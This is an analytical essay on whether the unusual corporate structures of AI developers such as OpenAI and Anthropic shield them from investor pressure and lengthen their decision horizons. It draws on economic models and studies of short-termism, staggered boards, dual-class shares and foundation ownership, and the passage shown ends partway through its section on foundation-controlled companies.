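# Do unusual corporate structures lengthen AI developers' decision horizons?

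## What would it mean for a company's structure to lengthen its horizon?

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems have unusual legal structures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors. The founders of both companies doubted that the profit motive would keep a dangerous technology safe. They wanted protection against investors and rivals who might push them to trade long-term safety for near-term position. Near-term position here means how a developer currently compares with its rivals in revenue, users, funding, computing power and model quality.

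The structures matter most when a company faces a choice such as whether to delay a new model that is ready for release. Customers have a promised delivery date, and the company has reserved the computing capacity to serve them, but the safety team wants three more months of testing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes nearly this situation. The sales staff want the release, the finance chief sees a revenue shortfall coming in the quarter, and somebody has to sign off on the missed target. What the company does depends on how heavily it discounts later results, whose losses it takes into account, and how far waiting would set it back against rivals. Discussions of corporate short-termism often fail to separate these three factors.

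### Patience, other people's losses, and rivals

A company's decision horizon is how far into the future it still gives weight to the consequences of its choices. Short-termism is giving up larger gains later for smaller gains sooner, usually under pressure from investors or pay incentives.

Say the three months cost the company c in lost business. The extra testing cuts the chance of a serious accident by p. The accident would come T years from now and would cost the company itself L. The company discounts later results at a yearly rate d. If it cares only about its own returns, it waits when

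p × L / (1 + d)^T > c

Suppose p is one percentage point, L is $20 billion and T is five years. A company that discounts at 20% a year values the testing at about $80 million today. A perfectly patient company, with d at zero, values it at $200 million. If the delay costs $150 million, the patient company waits and the impatient one releases. If the delay costs $300 million, both release.

Now suppose the same accident would cost people outside the company $500 billion. One percent of that is $5 billion, far more than any of the other sums, but the inequality omits it whatever the value of d. Competition can raise c. If customers who leave for rivals during the three months never come back, c might be $1 billion instead of $300 million, and a patient company has reason to take such a permanent loss more seriously than an impatient one would.

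The Harvard law professor Mark Roe distinguishes short-termism from the harm companies do to others. *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (Roe 2022) accepts that stock markets may lead companies to cut research or investment that would have paid off later, and calls the evidence on how often this happens divided. Roe argues that people mislabel pollution, mistreatment of workers and reckless banking as short-termism. In Roe's view, these problems concern "for whom the firm works", because the company keeps the profit while others bear the harm, in the long term as well as the short term. Roe's main example is DuPont, a chemical company that judges and commentators praised for its long-term outlook. For six decades it discharged a toxic chemical used in making Teflon, knowing the danger and declining inexpensive measures to reduce it. A shareholder who held the stock for all sixty years came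 out ahead, even though the company was eventually caught.

Roe also offers an explanation, particularly relevant to AI, for why companies sometimes seem to discount distant lawsuits more steeply than distant revenue. Liability fades with time because the company may have closed, the chain of causes may have become hard to prove, or the legal deadline for suing may have passed. In the calculation above, this lowers L but does not change d. In a catastrophe, L would also be capped, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has.

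Roe's argument is conceptual and DuPont is a single case, so neither shows how much of an AI developer's haste comes from impatience. They do show that a structure could make a developer more patient but no less willing to impose risks on the public. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it announced its trust in 2023. It argued that ordinary corporate governance serves the general public less well as the costs to people who never dealt with the company grow, and that AI might create such costs on an unprecedented scale. Much of what is popularly called "lengthening the horizon" is therefore the hope that a company will consider losses to a wider group of people.

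### Who decides in an ordinary company

Shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors. The board hires and fires the chief executive and other senior managers, who run the business from day to day. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's rules matter most here. *The Delaware Way*, the state's summary of those rules, lists long-term plans and strategy among the board's tasks.

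Directors and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. *Ask a MoFo*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says a fiduciary must "act for the benefit of another person" in everything the relationship covers. In an ordinary company, the directors serve the corporation and its stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a charity has no stockholders and that its directors owe their duty to its purposes.

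Delaware law lets directors pass up quick profit, though people often say that fiduciary duty forces companies to chase it. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if the directors acted in good faith and with due care and most of them had no conflict of interest. A conventional board could approve the three months of testing, explain that an accident would wreck the company's reputation, and expect to win if sued.

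However, directors of a conventional company may weigh other people's interests only so far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), a law firm's note on a Delaware ruling. Such a board may count the $20 billion that an accident would cost the company, but it may count the public's $500 billion only if doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests.

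### How investors apply pressure

If the law leaves directors this much room to wait, pressure to hurry must come from something other than the law, most directly from stockholders' votes. Only stockholders have the right to elect, remove or sue directors, as Anthropic points out, so directors don't have to answer to customers or the public for disappointing them.

The threat of a takeover can change how directors run a company even when nobody makes a bid. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why, using a model by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. A bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping some socially useful practice. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sells at the higher price, knowing that one holding will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep their posts foresee this and drop the practice themselves. A low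 share price adds to the pressure because it makes the company cheaper to buy. The share price also gives investors a continuous measure of the board's performance. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) speculated that some investors might value its stock at less because of its commitment to a public purpose.

Votes by public shareholders and hostile bids have so far mattered less to OpenAI and Anthropic than to listed companies, because both have grown on private money. The need for new funding has mattered far more. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, some of it from co-investors. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April. It would receive up to $30 billion more if it changed how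 it distributed its returns by about the end of the year, and only $10 billion more if it did not. OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion on December 26, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI had already announced in December 2024, before the deal, that it planned to restructure, so SoftBank's condition was not the origin of the plan, but it meant that abandoning the plan could have cost OpenAI $20 billion.

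Pay is the remaining channel. Directors often receive shares, as do most staff at young technology companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with large interests in future profits "superstakeholders", and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against their shareholders but left this group free to push for profit. The main evidence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reversed itself within days after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

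### Four structures and what each is meant to change

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Letting directors weigh these other interests somewhat weakens shareholders' lawsuits, but shareholders keep their votes, and under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* only they can sue to enforce the balance. OpenAI adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019. It limited returns to investors and employees to a fixed multiple, which OpenAI (2019) set at 100 times the stake for its first investors, and the excess went to the nonprofit. The cap affected funding and pay by reducing the reward for pursuing profit at any risk. Under nonprofit control, a charity's board appoints and can remove the directors of a for-profit company, so investors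 can't gain control through votes or a hostile takeover. OpenAI's nonprofit can also halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition critical of the company, counts this power among the main gains of the 2025 settlement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of the company's directors. The trust is also meant to limit investors' voting control, and keeping the trustees free of any stake is meant to prevent pay from swaying them.

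The nonprofit's board and the trust are both mission guardians, people or bodies empowered to override investors to protect a company's stated purpose. Both also give directors insulation, which is any rule that makes it hard for shareholders to remove directors or force a change of strategy. Neither supplies money, so even a developer with a perfectly insulated board has to persuade somebody to pay for its next data centre. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the usual criticism of guardians, which is that they will give way when the company needs funds, partners or its equity-paid staff. Fried and Reiter themselves worry that guardians who answer to nobody may also do too much, hurting both investors and the mission.

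### What would count as evidence

An episode counts as evidence that a structure worked if restraint was costly, if the structure caused it, and if it lasted.

Costly restraint means delaying, limiting or refusing something for safety and losing revenue, funding or position as a result. It resembles a costly signal in international relations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it backs down. The condition here is stricter, because the company must have lost something by holding firm. A mission statement doesn't meet it, because any company can publish one, whatever it plans to do, and loses nothing by doing so until the mission conflicts with making money.

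A safety measure that is also profitable fails as evidence of the structure's effect for another reason. Business customers want models that keep their data private and follow instructions, so a developer that cared only about profit would work on both. The public may benefit from that work, but it would have happened under any structure. Anthropic says that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most daily decisions, and that it does not expect its trust to intervene in them. If that is right, an outsider can learn very little about the trust from most of the company's safety work. The same problem applies to older companies controlled by foundations. Fried and Reiter note that the foundation's mission and the investors' interests mostly coincide at Hershey and at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, so decades of calm there do not show what would happen if they diverged.

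It is harder to show that a structure caused a decision than to show what the decision cost. Founders who choose an unusual structure are probably more cautious than most, and might have held a model back under a conventional one. A company may also delay because employees threaten to resign, a government intervenes, or a rival's setback means it loses little by waiting. The best evidence is a record showing that managers meant to go ahead and that a guardian with the power to stop them used it or threatened to. It would also help to find a comparable developer with a conventional structure that released a model in similar circumstances. This standard will miss some real effects, because managers who know that trustees can replace the board may drop a risky plan before anyone proposes it, and no outsider will hear of it. The lack of a recorded veto is therefore only weak evidence that a structure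 has no effect, though it gives no reason to credit the structure with one.

To meet the condition of lasting, a decision must stand until the reason for it has gone, and the power behind it must survive until the next hard choice. A three-month delay can meet this condition even though it ends after three months. The Ben & Jerry's case met the other conditions but failed this one. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. The structure clearly caused that decision, and Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight that followed. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with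 one of the disputes the paper covers.) But in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel permanently.

OpenAI's cap on returns did not last either. In 2019 investors and employees signed agreements putting the company's mission before their financial stakes. *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, in The Flaw, quotes a May 2025 letter in which Altman told staff that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". OpenAI's *Our structure* confirms that all its shareholders now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their gains.

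A company's finances affect how long it can exercise restraint. Sharma proposes that a finance chief model a 90-day delay before every launch, including which computing bills would continue and what would happen to cash and compensation. A company that could not get through those 90 days would be unable to use its right to pause.

Suppose the developer with the finished model does wait three months. The wait would be convincing evidence that the structure lengthened its horizon if the chief executive wanted to ship, the directors refused because of who had appointed them, quarterly results fell short, and the same people still had the power to refuse the next time. If the company's largest customers had asked for the extra tests, waiting was good business. If the chief executive had wanted to wait all along, an ordinary board could have hired the same person. If the trustees insisted and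 the investors stripped them of their powers before the next model was ready, the structure worked once.

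## Does pressure from investors shorten companies' horizons?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic built their structures on the assumption that ordinary investors make managers hurry. Economists have argued about that assumption since the 1980s. The finance economist Michael Jensen rejected it because he believed markets were efficient. He argued that if inflated earnings can't systematically fool investors, a manager who gives up good long-term projects to raise this year's earnings will only drive the share price down. Managers who care about the price should therefore be patient, and impatience should be limited to those who own little stock and earn bonuses on accounting profits, or who misunderstand what moves share prices.

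Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, found a gap in this argument. In Stein's model, investors are rational and aren't fooled, but managers who care about the share price still sacrifice the company's long-term value, and they sacrifice more of it the more they care about the price.

### How a rational market can cause short-termism

A company's earnings in any year have a lasting part, which changes slowly, and a transitory part, which is gone the next year. Investors see only the total, so they treat a good year as partial evidence of good years ahead. For each extra dollar of earnings, they raise their forecast for every later year by a fraction α of a dollar. This fraction is close to zero if changes in earnings are mostly transitory and close to one if they are mostly lasting.

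Managers can also move earnings from next year into this one. They might cut customer support, or raise prices and lose market share later, and investors can't tell the resulting profit from ordinary profit. Stein treats this as borrowing from next year's earnings at a bad rate. The first dollar borrowed reduces next year's earnings by 1 + r dollars, where r is the return that shareholders require. Each further dollar costs more, because managers give up their least valuable projects first. Managers who cared only about the company's long-run value would borrow nothing.

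Now let the manager own shares and plan to sell a fraction π of them this year. The manager keeps borrowing until the cost next year of one more dollar today, c′, reaches

c′ = (1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

Suppose r is 10%, π is 5% and α is one half, and for simplicity that the manager owns the whole company. One more dollar of reported earnings raises the forecast for every future year by 50 cents, which is worth $5 today at a 10% discount rate. By selling 5% of the shares at the higher price, the manager gains 25 cents on top of the dollar itself. The manager bears next year's loss only on the 95% of shares still held. The manager will therefore give up as much as $1.45 next year to report one more dollar now, though giving up more than $1.10 destroys value. This means the company turns down projects that return less than 45% a year when it should accept any that return more than 10%.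 If π is zero, the formula gives $1.10 and the distortion disappears.

Investors estimate how much a manager in this position would borrow from future earnings, subtract it from reported earnings and value the company correctly. But the manager can't stop padding earnings without leaving the company undervalued, because investors will subtract the expected padding whether or not it is there. If investors trusted everyone to report unpadded earnings, any manager could raise the share price by padding. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by cooperating but neither has a reason to.

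By the same logic, managers will cut spending that investors can't distinguish from general running costs. Cancelling a factory would mislead nobody, because investors can see whether it has been built. Researchers who look for short-termism in company accounts will therefore have trouble finding it. Stein also responds to Jensen's evidence that share prices rise when companies announce new investment. If managers approve only projects that clear a 45% hurdle, an approved project is good news, so the price rises are consistent with short-termism.

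Executives describe a similar trap. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) emailed a survey to 3,174 members of an association of financial executives and handed out paper copies at a conference in November 2003. About one in ten replied, giving usable answers from 312 listed companies. Eighty percent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

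One question made the trade-off explicit. The company's capital costs 12% a year, and a project of ordinary risk would return 16%. When taking the project would leave earnings exactly at the level analysts had forecast, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. When it would leave earnings ten cents a share short, the figure dropped to 59%. (The survey's best-known number, 78%, is the share of executives who would give up value to keep earnings smooth, and it includes those who would give up only a little.)

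According to the executives, ten cents matters so much because investors assume that any healthy company can find a cent or two when it needs to, and conclude that a company that misses its target must be hiding something worse. This fits Stein's model, in which investors expect companies to pad their earnings and discount them accordingly. Most executives thought meeting the target was the lesser evil, given how hard investors punish a miss.

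About nine in ten of the people approached did not answer, and those who did worked for companies that were larger and more profitable than most. Executives may also act differently on a real project than they predicted they would on a hypothetical one. But they had no obvious motive to invent a failing of this kind, and the true figures could be higher.

### Do listed companies invest less?

If tradable shares create the pressure, similar companies without them should invest more. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, tested this using anonymous accounts of private American companies, which the data firm Sageworks had collected from the companies' accountants. They matched each listed company with a private one of similar size in the same industry, giving a sample of 2,595 listed and 1,476 private companies over about a decade from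 2001. On average, the private companies added fixed assets worth 6.8% of their total assets each year, compared with 3.7% for the listed ones. Private companies also raised their investment about four times as strongly as listed ones when growing sales pointed to better opportunities.

Impatience is only one possible cause of such a gap. The private owners might have been building empires, or the managers of listed companies might have preferred a quiet life. Asker and colleagues therefore tested a prediction specific to short-termism. In industries where share prices barely react to earnings news, managers gain little by padding earnings, so listed and private companies should respond to opportunities in the same way, and the study found that they did. In industries where prices reacted more strongly, listed companies responded less, while private companies responded much as they did elsewhere.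 This is the study's most persuasive result, because neither empire-building nor a preference for a quiet life easily explains it.

But the result may not hold for larger companies. Seven in ten of the matched listed companies came from the smallest tenth of the stock market. The largest tenth of listed companies, which the economists examined separately, responded to opportunities more strongly than the private companies did. The Sageworks data also omit research and development (R&D), which accountants usually record as a running cost.

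*The Long and Short of It*, by Feldman and co-authors, reached the opposite conclusion. It used US corporate tax returns, which cover a much wider range of companies and record R&D, and found that listed companies invest more than comparable private ones, particularly in R&D. Listing gives a company cheaper capital, which matters most for research because lenders dislike funding projects that leave them nothing to repossess if they fail. This advantage may outweigh any pressure to cut investment. The tax returns are probably the better guide to AI developers, which are large and spend heavily on research. Studies of single industries also disagree. Asker and colleagues cite one by Sheen on chemical makers that matches their own result, and one by Gilje and Taillard in which listed natural-gas producers reacted more strongly to changing prices than private ones.

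Going public could also change the kind of research a company does without changing the amount. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed a public offering with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. The filings date from 1985 to 2003 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013). Comparing companies only before and after they went public would have been misleading, because many list just after a breakthrough and would have become less inventive anyway.

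Companies that withdraw a planned public offering might be in trouble, so Bernstein used market movements in the two months after a company filed to go public. A company was more likely to withdraw if the NASDAQ index fell during that period, but those movements should have no other connection with what its engineers invented over the next five years. Market movements outside the two months did not predict inventions. Among companies that went public because the market held up, the novelty of patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40%, though the companies filed as many patents as before. Their leading inventors were more likely to leave, and those who stayed did less original work. The companies made up some of the loss by buying other firms, and acquired patents accounted for almost a third of their portfolios within five years.

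Of the studies here, Bernstein's shows most convincingly that the listing itself made the difference, though the reason is less certain. Bernstein found some support for the idea that managers of listed companies avoid risky research because a failure could end their careers. But an offering also raises money, and a company with a good invention and new capital may sensibly turn from exploring to selling. That change of strategy need not mean a shorter decision horizon.

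### Did the companies give up anything valuable?

Cutting a project is short-termism only if the project was worth more than the money saved. Economists can observe spending far more easily than what a project is worth, and this has been a problem for even the most careful work in the field.

Chief executives receive much of their pay in shares and options that they can't sell or exercise until they vest, often several years later. An executive with a large block vesting this quarter has good reason to want a high share price now. A grant made years earlier set the vesting date, so the date is unlikely to have much to do with the company's current opportunities. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) used these dates to measure short-term incentives, and the measure is about as close as real data come to Stein's π. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation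 larger, the growth of R&D and net capital spending, scaled by total assets, fell by an annualised 0.2%, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters, and chief executives tended to sell just afterwards.

The projects may have been wasteful, and the coming sale may simply have led the executive to judge them more carefully. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of a drive for efficiency, such as lower operating costs, and found none. The effect was also generally weaker at companies with large shareholders, who have an incentive to look past current earnings. Both results support short-termism as the explanation, but only indirectly. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, acknowledges that even where pay clearly causes a decision, it is hard to show that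 the decision reduces long-term value.

Cancer research gives better evidence of what companies leave undone. A company testing a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer, so trials take longest where patients would have survived for years anyway. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials. Cougar Biotechnology, a private company, funded a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the National Cancer Institute, a public body, supported an eighteen-year trial in patients with early-stage disease.

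The economists found the same pattern across trials registered from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, while just over 6,000 were for cancers that had not spread, which had a survival rate of about 70%. Only a few hundred trials tested ways to prevent cancer.

Two findings suggest that slow trials, and not just a lack of promising ideas, discourage research on early cancers. For some cancers, regulators accept an earlier sign of success than survival, and research on those cancers was no scarcer when patients lived longer. Privately financed research was also more biased against slow trials than publicly financed research. Budish and colleagues estimate that long waits to bring treatments to market deprived American patients diagnosed in 2003 of about 890,000 years of life.

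That number measures the whole effect of slow trials, including research that a public-spirited funder might also have postponed in favour of quicker results. Budish and colleagues also cannot say how much of the companies' reluctance came from impatience. An American patent lasts 20 years and companies usually file at the moment of discovery, so an 18-year trial leaves little time for patent-protected sales, and even a perfectly patient company would avoid it.

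Critics have accused American companies of short-termism since about 1980. The University of Chicago economist Steven Kaplan argues that if they had been right, decades of neglected investment would have reduced profits by now, but profits have been high by historical standards. Investors have also put large sums into venture capital funds, which back young companies with distant payoffs. Roe adds that corporate R&D in the United States has risen, and that some of the stock market's most highly valued companies have been technology companies known for investing far ahead.

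Aggregate figures like these can't rule out the behaviour Stein described. Profits may rise because competition weakens, and cuts to customer support would not appear in national R&D totals. But the figures do limit how much damage short-termism could plausibly be doing. Asker and colleagues also report that a study of American manufacturers taken off the stock market found no gain in productivity afterwards, which counts against the strongest claims about short-termism. Managers do seem to trim some spending when they face an earnings target or are about to sell shares. Whether listed companies as a whole invest too little is still disputed, though the largest probably don't.

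### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers have found patient investors, who have paid for years of heavy spending on chips and research whose main payoff, if it comes, is still some way off. SoftBank did set a condition for investing the full sum in OpenAI, but it concerned how the company would share out its returns rather than how soon it would earn them.

Stein's model can explain their patience. Jensen had argued that stock markets don't discourage long-term projects, because start-ups such as the biotechnology company Genentech had high share prices while losing money. Stein replied that current earnings tell investors very little about a company whose main product doesn't exist yet, so its managers gain little by inflating them. In the example above, lowering α from one half to one tenth reduces the hurdle for new projects from 45% to about 22%. A money manager told Stein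 that analysts joked about such companies, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Graham and colleagues' interviews with finance chiefs at 20 companies fit this pattern. Two of the companies had stopped giving investors earnings guidance, and both had been losing money for several quarters. Pressure for quarterly profit may therefore reach AI developers later, as they mature, and perhaps sooner at Anthropic if it completes its planned public offering.

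Investors can support long-term investments without planning to hold their shares for long. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that a shareholder can profit from a long-term investment well before it pays off, because the share price rises once other investors recognise the investment's value. A fund that plans to sell next year can therefore support a data centre that will take ten years to earn back its cost.

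Investors who ignore earnings must judge a developer by other measures. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that must choose between pursuing growth and pursuing profit margins, and observe that investors can shift their emphasis between the two. AI investors seem to have emphasized growth. If they treat this year's revenue growth and the quality of the latest model as evidence of which developer will lead in five years, those measures play the role that earnings play in Stein's model, and α could be high.

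The developer that could spend three more months testing a finished model can improve its position this quarter by releasing it now. Investors can see the release and the revenue, but they can hardly judge how thorough the testing was. They may guess that every developer hurries and discount the results accordingly, but a developer that takes the three months will still look as if it has fallen behind. π would also be high here, since Stein interprets it partly as a company's dependence on selling new shares, and a developer that must keep raising billions for computing depends heavily on such sales.

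None of the studies above tests this version of the model, and investors may not infer that much from a single release. Competition for customers would also push developers to release early even if each had a single, patient owner. A rushed launch is therefore weak evidence of pressure from investors.

If the pressure does work this way, the usual measures of short-termism won't detect it. Asker and colleagues measured growth in fixed assets, and by that standard a developer that keeps building and equipping data centres is very far-sighted. But managers in Stein's model don't cut investments that investors can see, and investors can see data centres. Cuts to safety testing, like cuts to customer support, are hard to see from outside and do their harm later. The same investors could therefore push a developer to spend too much on computing and too little on testing.

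Staying private may not protect a developer much from investor pressure. The private companies that invested freely in the Sageworks data were mostly small, and Asker and colleagues expected their owners to be patient because the owners usually ran them. In a 2003 Federal Reserve survey they cite, 94% of the larger private firms had fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling shareholder managed 83% of them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have raised large sums from outsiders who will want to sell eventually. Google and Microsoft are among the very large listed companies whose investment responded most strongly to new opportunities, so a stock market listing alone is a poor reason to expect them to neglect the long term.

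The findings about staff probably apply more directly. Edmans and colleagues' results suggest that when people can sell their shares affects their decisions separately from how many shares they own. A share sale planned for shortly after a model launch would deserve attention at a developer where most senior staff hold stock. Bernstein's finding about departing inventors raises a different concern. If a developer's caution depends on particular researchers who leave after a public offering, the company could become less careful without any shareholder asking for it.

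Cancer prevention may be the nearest parallel to safety work, since success takes years to demonstrate and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. By the time of Budish and colleagues' study, American regulators had approved six prevention treatments, all of which depended either on a measure of success that could be observed sooner or on publicly funded trials. Even directors fully protected from shareholders would have faced the same slow trials and 20-year patents.

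## Do companies shielded from their investors plan further ahead?

If investors sometimes push managers to hurry, protecting managers from investors might let them slow down. Companies outside AI have tried this for decades. Some elect their directors a few at a time, some give their founders extra votes, and some belong to charitable foundations. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust serve the same purpose but are newer, so most of the evidence on such protection comes from the older companies.

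### Boards that take two elections to replace

Shareholders of most large American companies elect the whole board every year. A staggered board usually has three groups of directors, and shareholders elect one group a year, so winning a majority of seats takes two elections.

The delay matters because of a takeover defence called the poison pill. If a bidder buys more than a set share of the company, usually 10 to 20%, without the board's approval, the other shareholders may buy new stock at a steep discount, which makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. Any board can adopt a pill without asking shareholders. A bidder can get round it by electing directors who will cancel it. That can take weeks if the whole board stands for election at once, and more than a year if the board is staggered.

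Bebchuk (2013), in *The Myth That Insulating Boards Serves Long-Term Value*, accepted that fear of removal might distort some long-term decisions. But he argued that shareholders' power to remove managers also has long-term benefits, because it discourages managers from slacking or building empires and lets shareholders get rid of those who do. He complained that supporters of insulation counted the benefit of letting good managers finish long projects but ignored the harm of letting bad managers stay.

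Bebchuk also looked at how patient investors vote. CalPERS, which invests the pensions of California's public employees, owes payments decades from now, and Vanguard's index funds hold shares in whole markets indefinitely. Both oppose staggered boards. Between 1999 and 2012, more than 60% of the S&P 500 companies with staggered boards gave them up, and shareholders who had watched this happen voted against the remaining ones by growing margins.

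Several studies supported Bebchuk. One by Gompers, Ishii and Metrick counted how many of 24 provisions weakening shareholders each company had. In the 1990s, companies with more of them had lower profits, slower sales growth and lower market values. Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that companies with staggered boards were worth less. (Bebchuk was also a campaigner, whose Harvard programme had helped investors end staggered boards at more than forty large companies.)

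These are correlations, and struggling companies may be more reluctant to give up their protection. Cohen and Wang (2013), in *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?*, addressed this problem by studying share prices around two Delaware court rulings from 2010. The first weakened staggered boards at some companies, and the second overturned it within two months. Prices moved as if investors thought staggered boards reduced a company's value, and Cohen and Wang (2017) reaffirmed this conclusion in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*. But the dispute is about whether investors undervalue distant profits, and their reactions over a few days can't settle that.

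### The Massachusetts experiment

A Massachusetts law passed in 1990 provides a better test because it gave dozens of companies staggered boards they had not chosen. In March of that year, the British group BTR offered $75 a share for Norton, a Massachusetts sandpaper manufacturer, about 50% more than the shares had cost a month earlier. Norton had a poison pill, so BTR also set out to replace its directors. Norton's managers went to the state legislature, which about a month later passed the law staggering the boards of companies incorporated in the state. Less than two weeks after that, Norton agreed to sell itself to a French company for more money, but the law stayed in force.

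*Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (Daines, Li and Wang, 2021) compared 57 of these companies with 114 similar ones incorporated in other states. Its main measure was Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. The two groups had followed similar paths before 1990, but over the next seven years Tobin's Q rose by 14.3% at the Massachusetts companies relative to the others. The Massachusetts companies also became more profitable, invested 9.4% more in research and equipment, and obtained 10.1% more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

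The gain in value came from companies that were young or spent heavily on research, where Tobin's Q rose by 17.7%. Among those that Wall Street analysts also covered, it rose by about 25%. Older companies that did little research gained almost nothing.

We would expect this pattern if shielding companies from their investors corrects short-termism. Outsiders can't easily tell what half-finished research is worth, so a bidder might buy the company cheaply, or shareholders might remove the directors, before the research earns a return. The threat of a takeover can therefore affect even companies that have no meaningful earnings to inflate.

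This evidence is limited because the sample is small, about half of it is information technology companies, and all of the affected companies were incorporated in one state. Something other than the law could have lifted young Massachusetts technology companies in the 1990s. Daines and colleagues checked 33 Massachusetts companies that already had staggered boards or dual-class shares and found no similar rise, but only ten of those were in information technology. Cremers, Litov and Sepe used the same law as one test in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016). According to Daines and colleagues, that test found that Massachusetts companies in general became more valuable, not specifically the ones whose boards the law had changed. Daines and colleagues attribute the difference to their own closer matching of companies by industry.

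Investors disliked the law, and the affected companies' shares fell when it passed. Daines and colleagues think the market took years to learn what staggered boards were worth. Someone who bought equal amounts of the affected companies' shares in May 1990 would have made 320% by the end of 1997, compared with 281% on the matched companies. That gap is not very large over seven and a half years. The results for investment and patents are more persuasive, because they show managers behaving differently.

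Bebchuk and Daines may both be right, but about different companies. In a much larger sample of listed companies from 1990 to 2007, Daines and colleagues found that staggered boards were associated with a Tobin's Q about 11% higher at small, young companies that were hard to value, and about 3% lower at the rest. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the Massachusetts results and with Cohen and Wang's negative findings, which came mainly from companies worth more than $1 billion. Daines and colleagues suggest that young companies adopt staggered boards with an expiry date.

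OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit neatly into either group. They are young and do a great deal of research that outsiders have trouble judging, which suggests that insulation would help them. But they are also very large, while the average company affected by the Massachusetts law was smaller than nearly four-fifths of the listed companies in the standard database.

### Founders with extra votes

Dual-class shares protect managers more completely. The company sells shares with one vote each, or none, to the public, while the founders keep shares with many votes each. Other shareholders can't remove a founder who holds most of the votes, no matter how many elections they wait through.

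These arrangements have become common. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) lists 22 technology companies that went public in the United States in 1980, none with dual-class shares. In 2025, 15 out of 31 had more than one class, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Across all industries the proportion was 41%, up from about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic's filing includes a special founders' share.

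Ritter also found that since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not explain this difference. Founders are most able to insist on extra votes when investors are eager to own their companies, and such companies might have done well under any voting rules. The returns also depend on the price at which the shares started trading, so if investors marked down dual-class companies because they disliked the unequal voting rights, later returns would look better even if the companies were run no differently.

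Three years is also too short to test the main worry about founder control, which is that as the company ages, the founder's original insight may go out of date while the founder still holds the votes. The Massachusetts results give some reason to expect protection to become less valuable as a company matures. However, they concern a weaker kind of protection, and Daines and colleagues left companies with dual-class shares out of their main sample.

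Founder control reduces what it costs a founder to act on principle. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company's stock and most of its votes. Giving up $100 million of the company's value for a cause costs the founder $10 million and the other shareholders $90 million. Fried and Reiter describe the founders of Ben & Jerry's in these terms. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield kept control through dual-class shares after the company went public in 1984, and they used it to pay good wages and to oppose giving cows growth hormone. By 1999 the stock had lost nearly half its peak value, which attracted buyers. The company sold itself to Unilever the next year, ending the protection that the founders' votes had given its social mission.

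### Owners that never retire

A foundation can keep its votes indefinitely. In Denmark, foundations control Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Novo Nordisk has public shareholders, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors, so hostile bids are hopeless and activist hedge funds have almost no leverage. In the United States, a trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes at Hershey.

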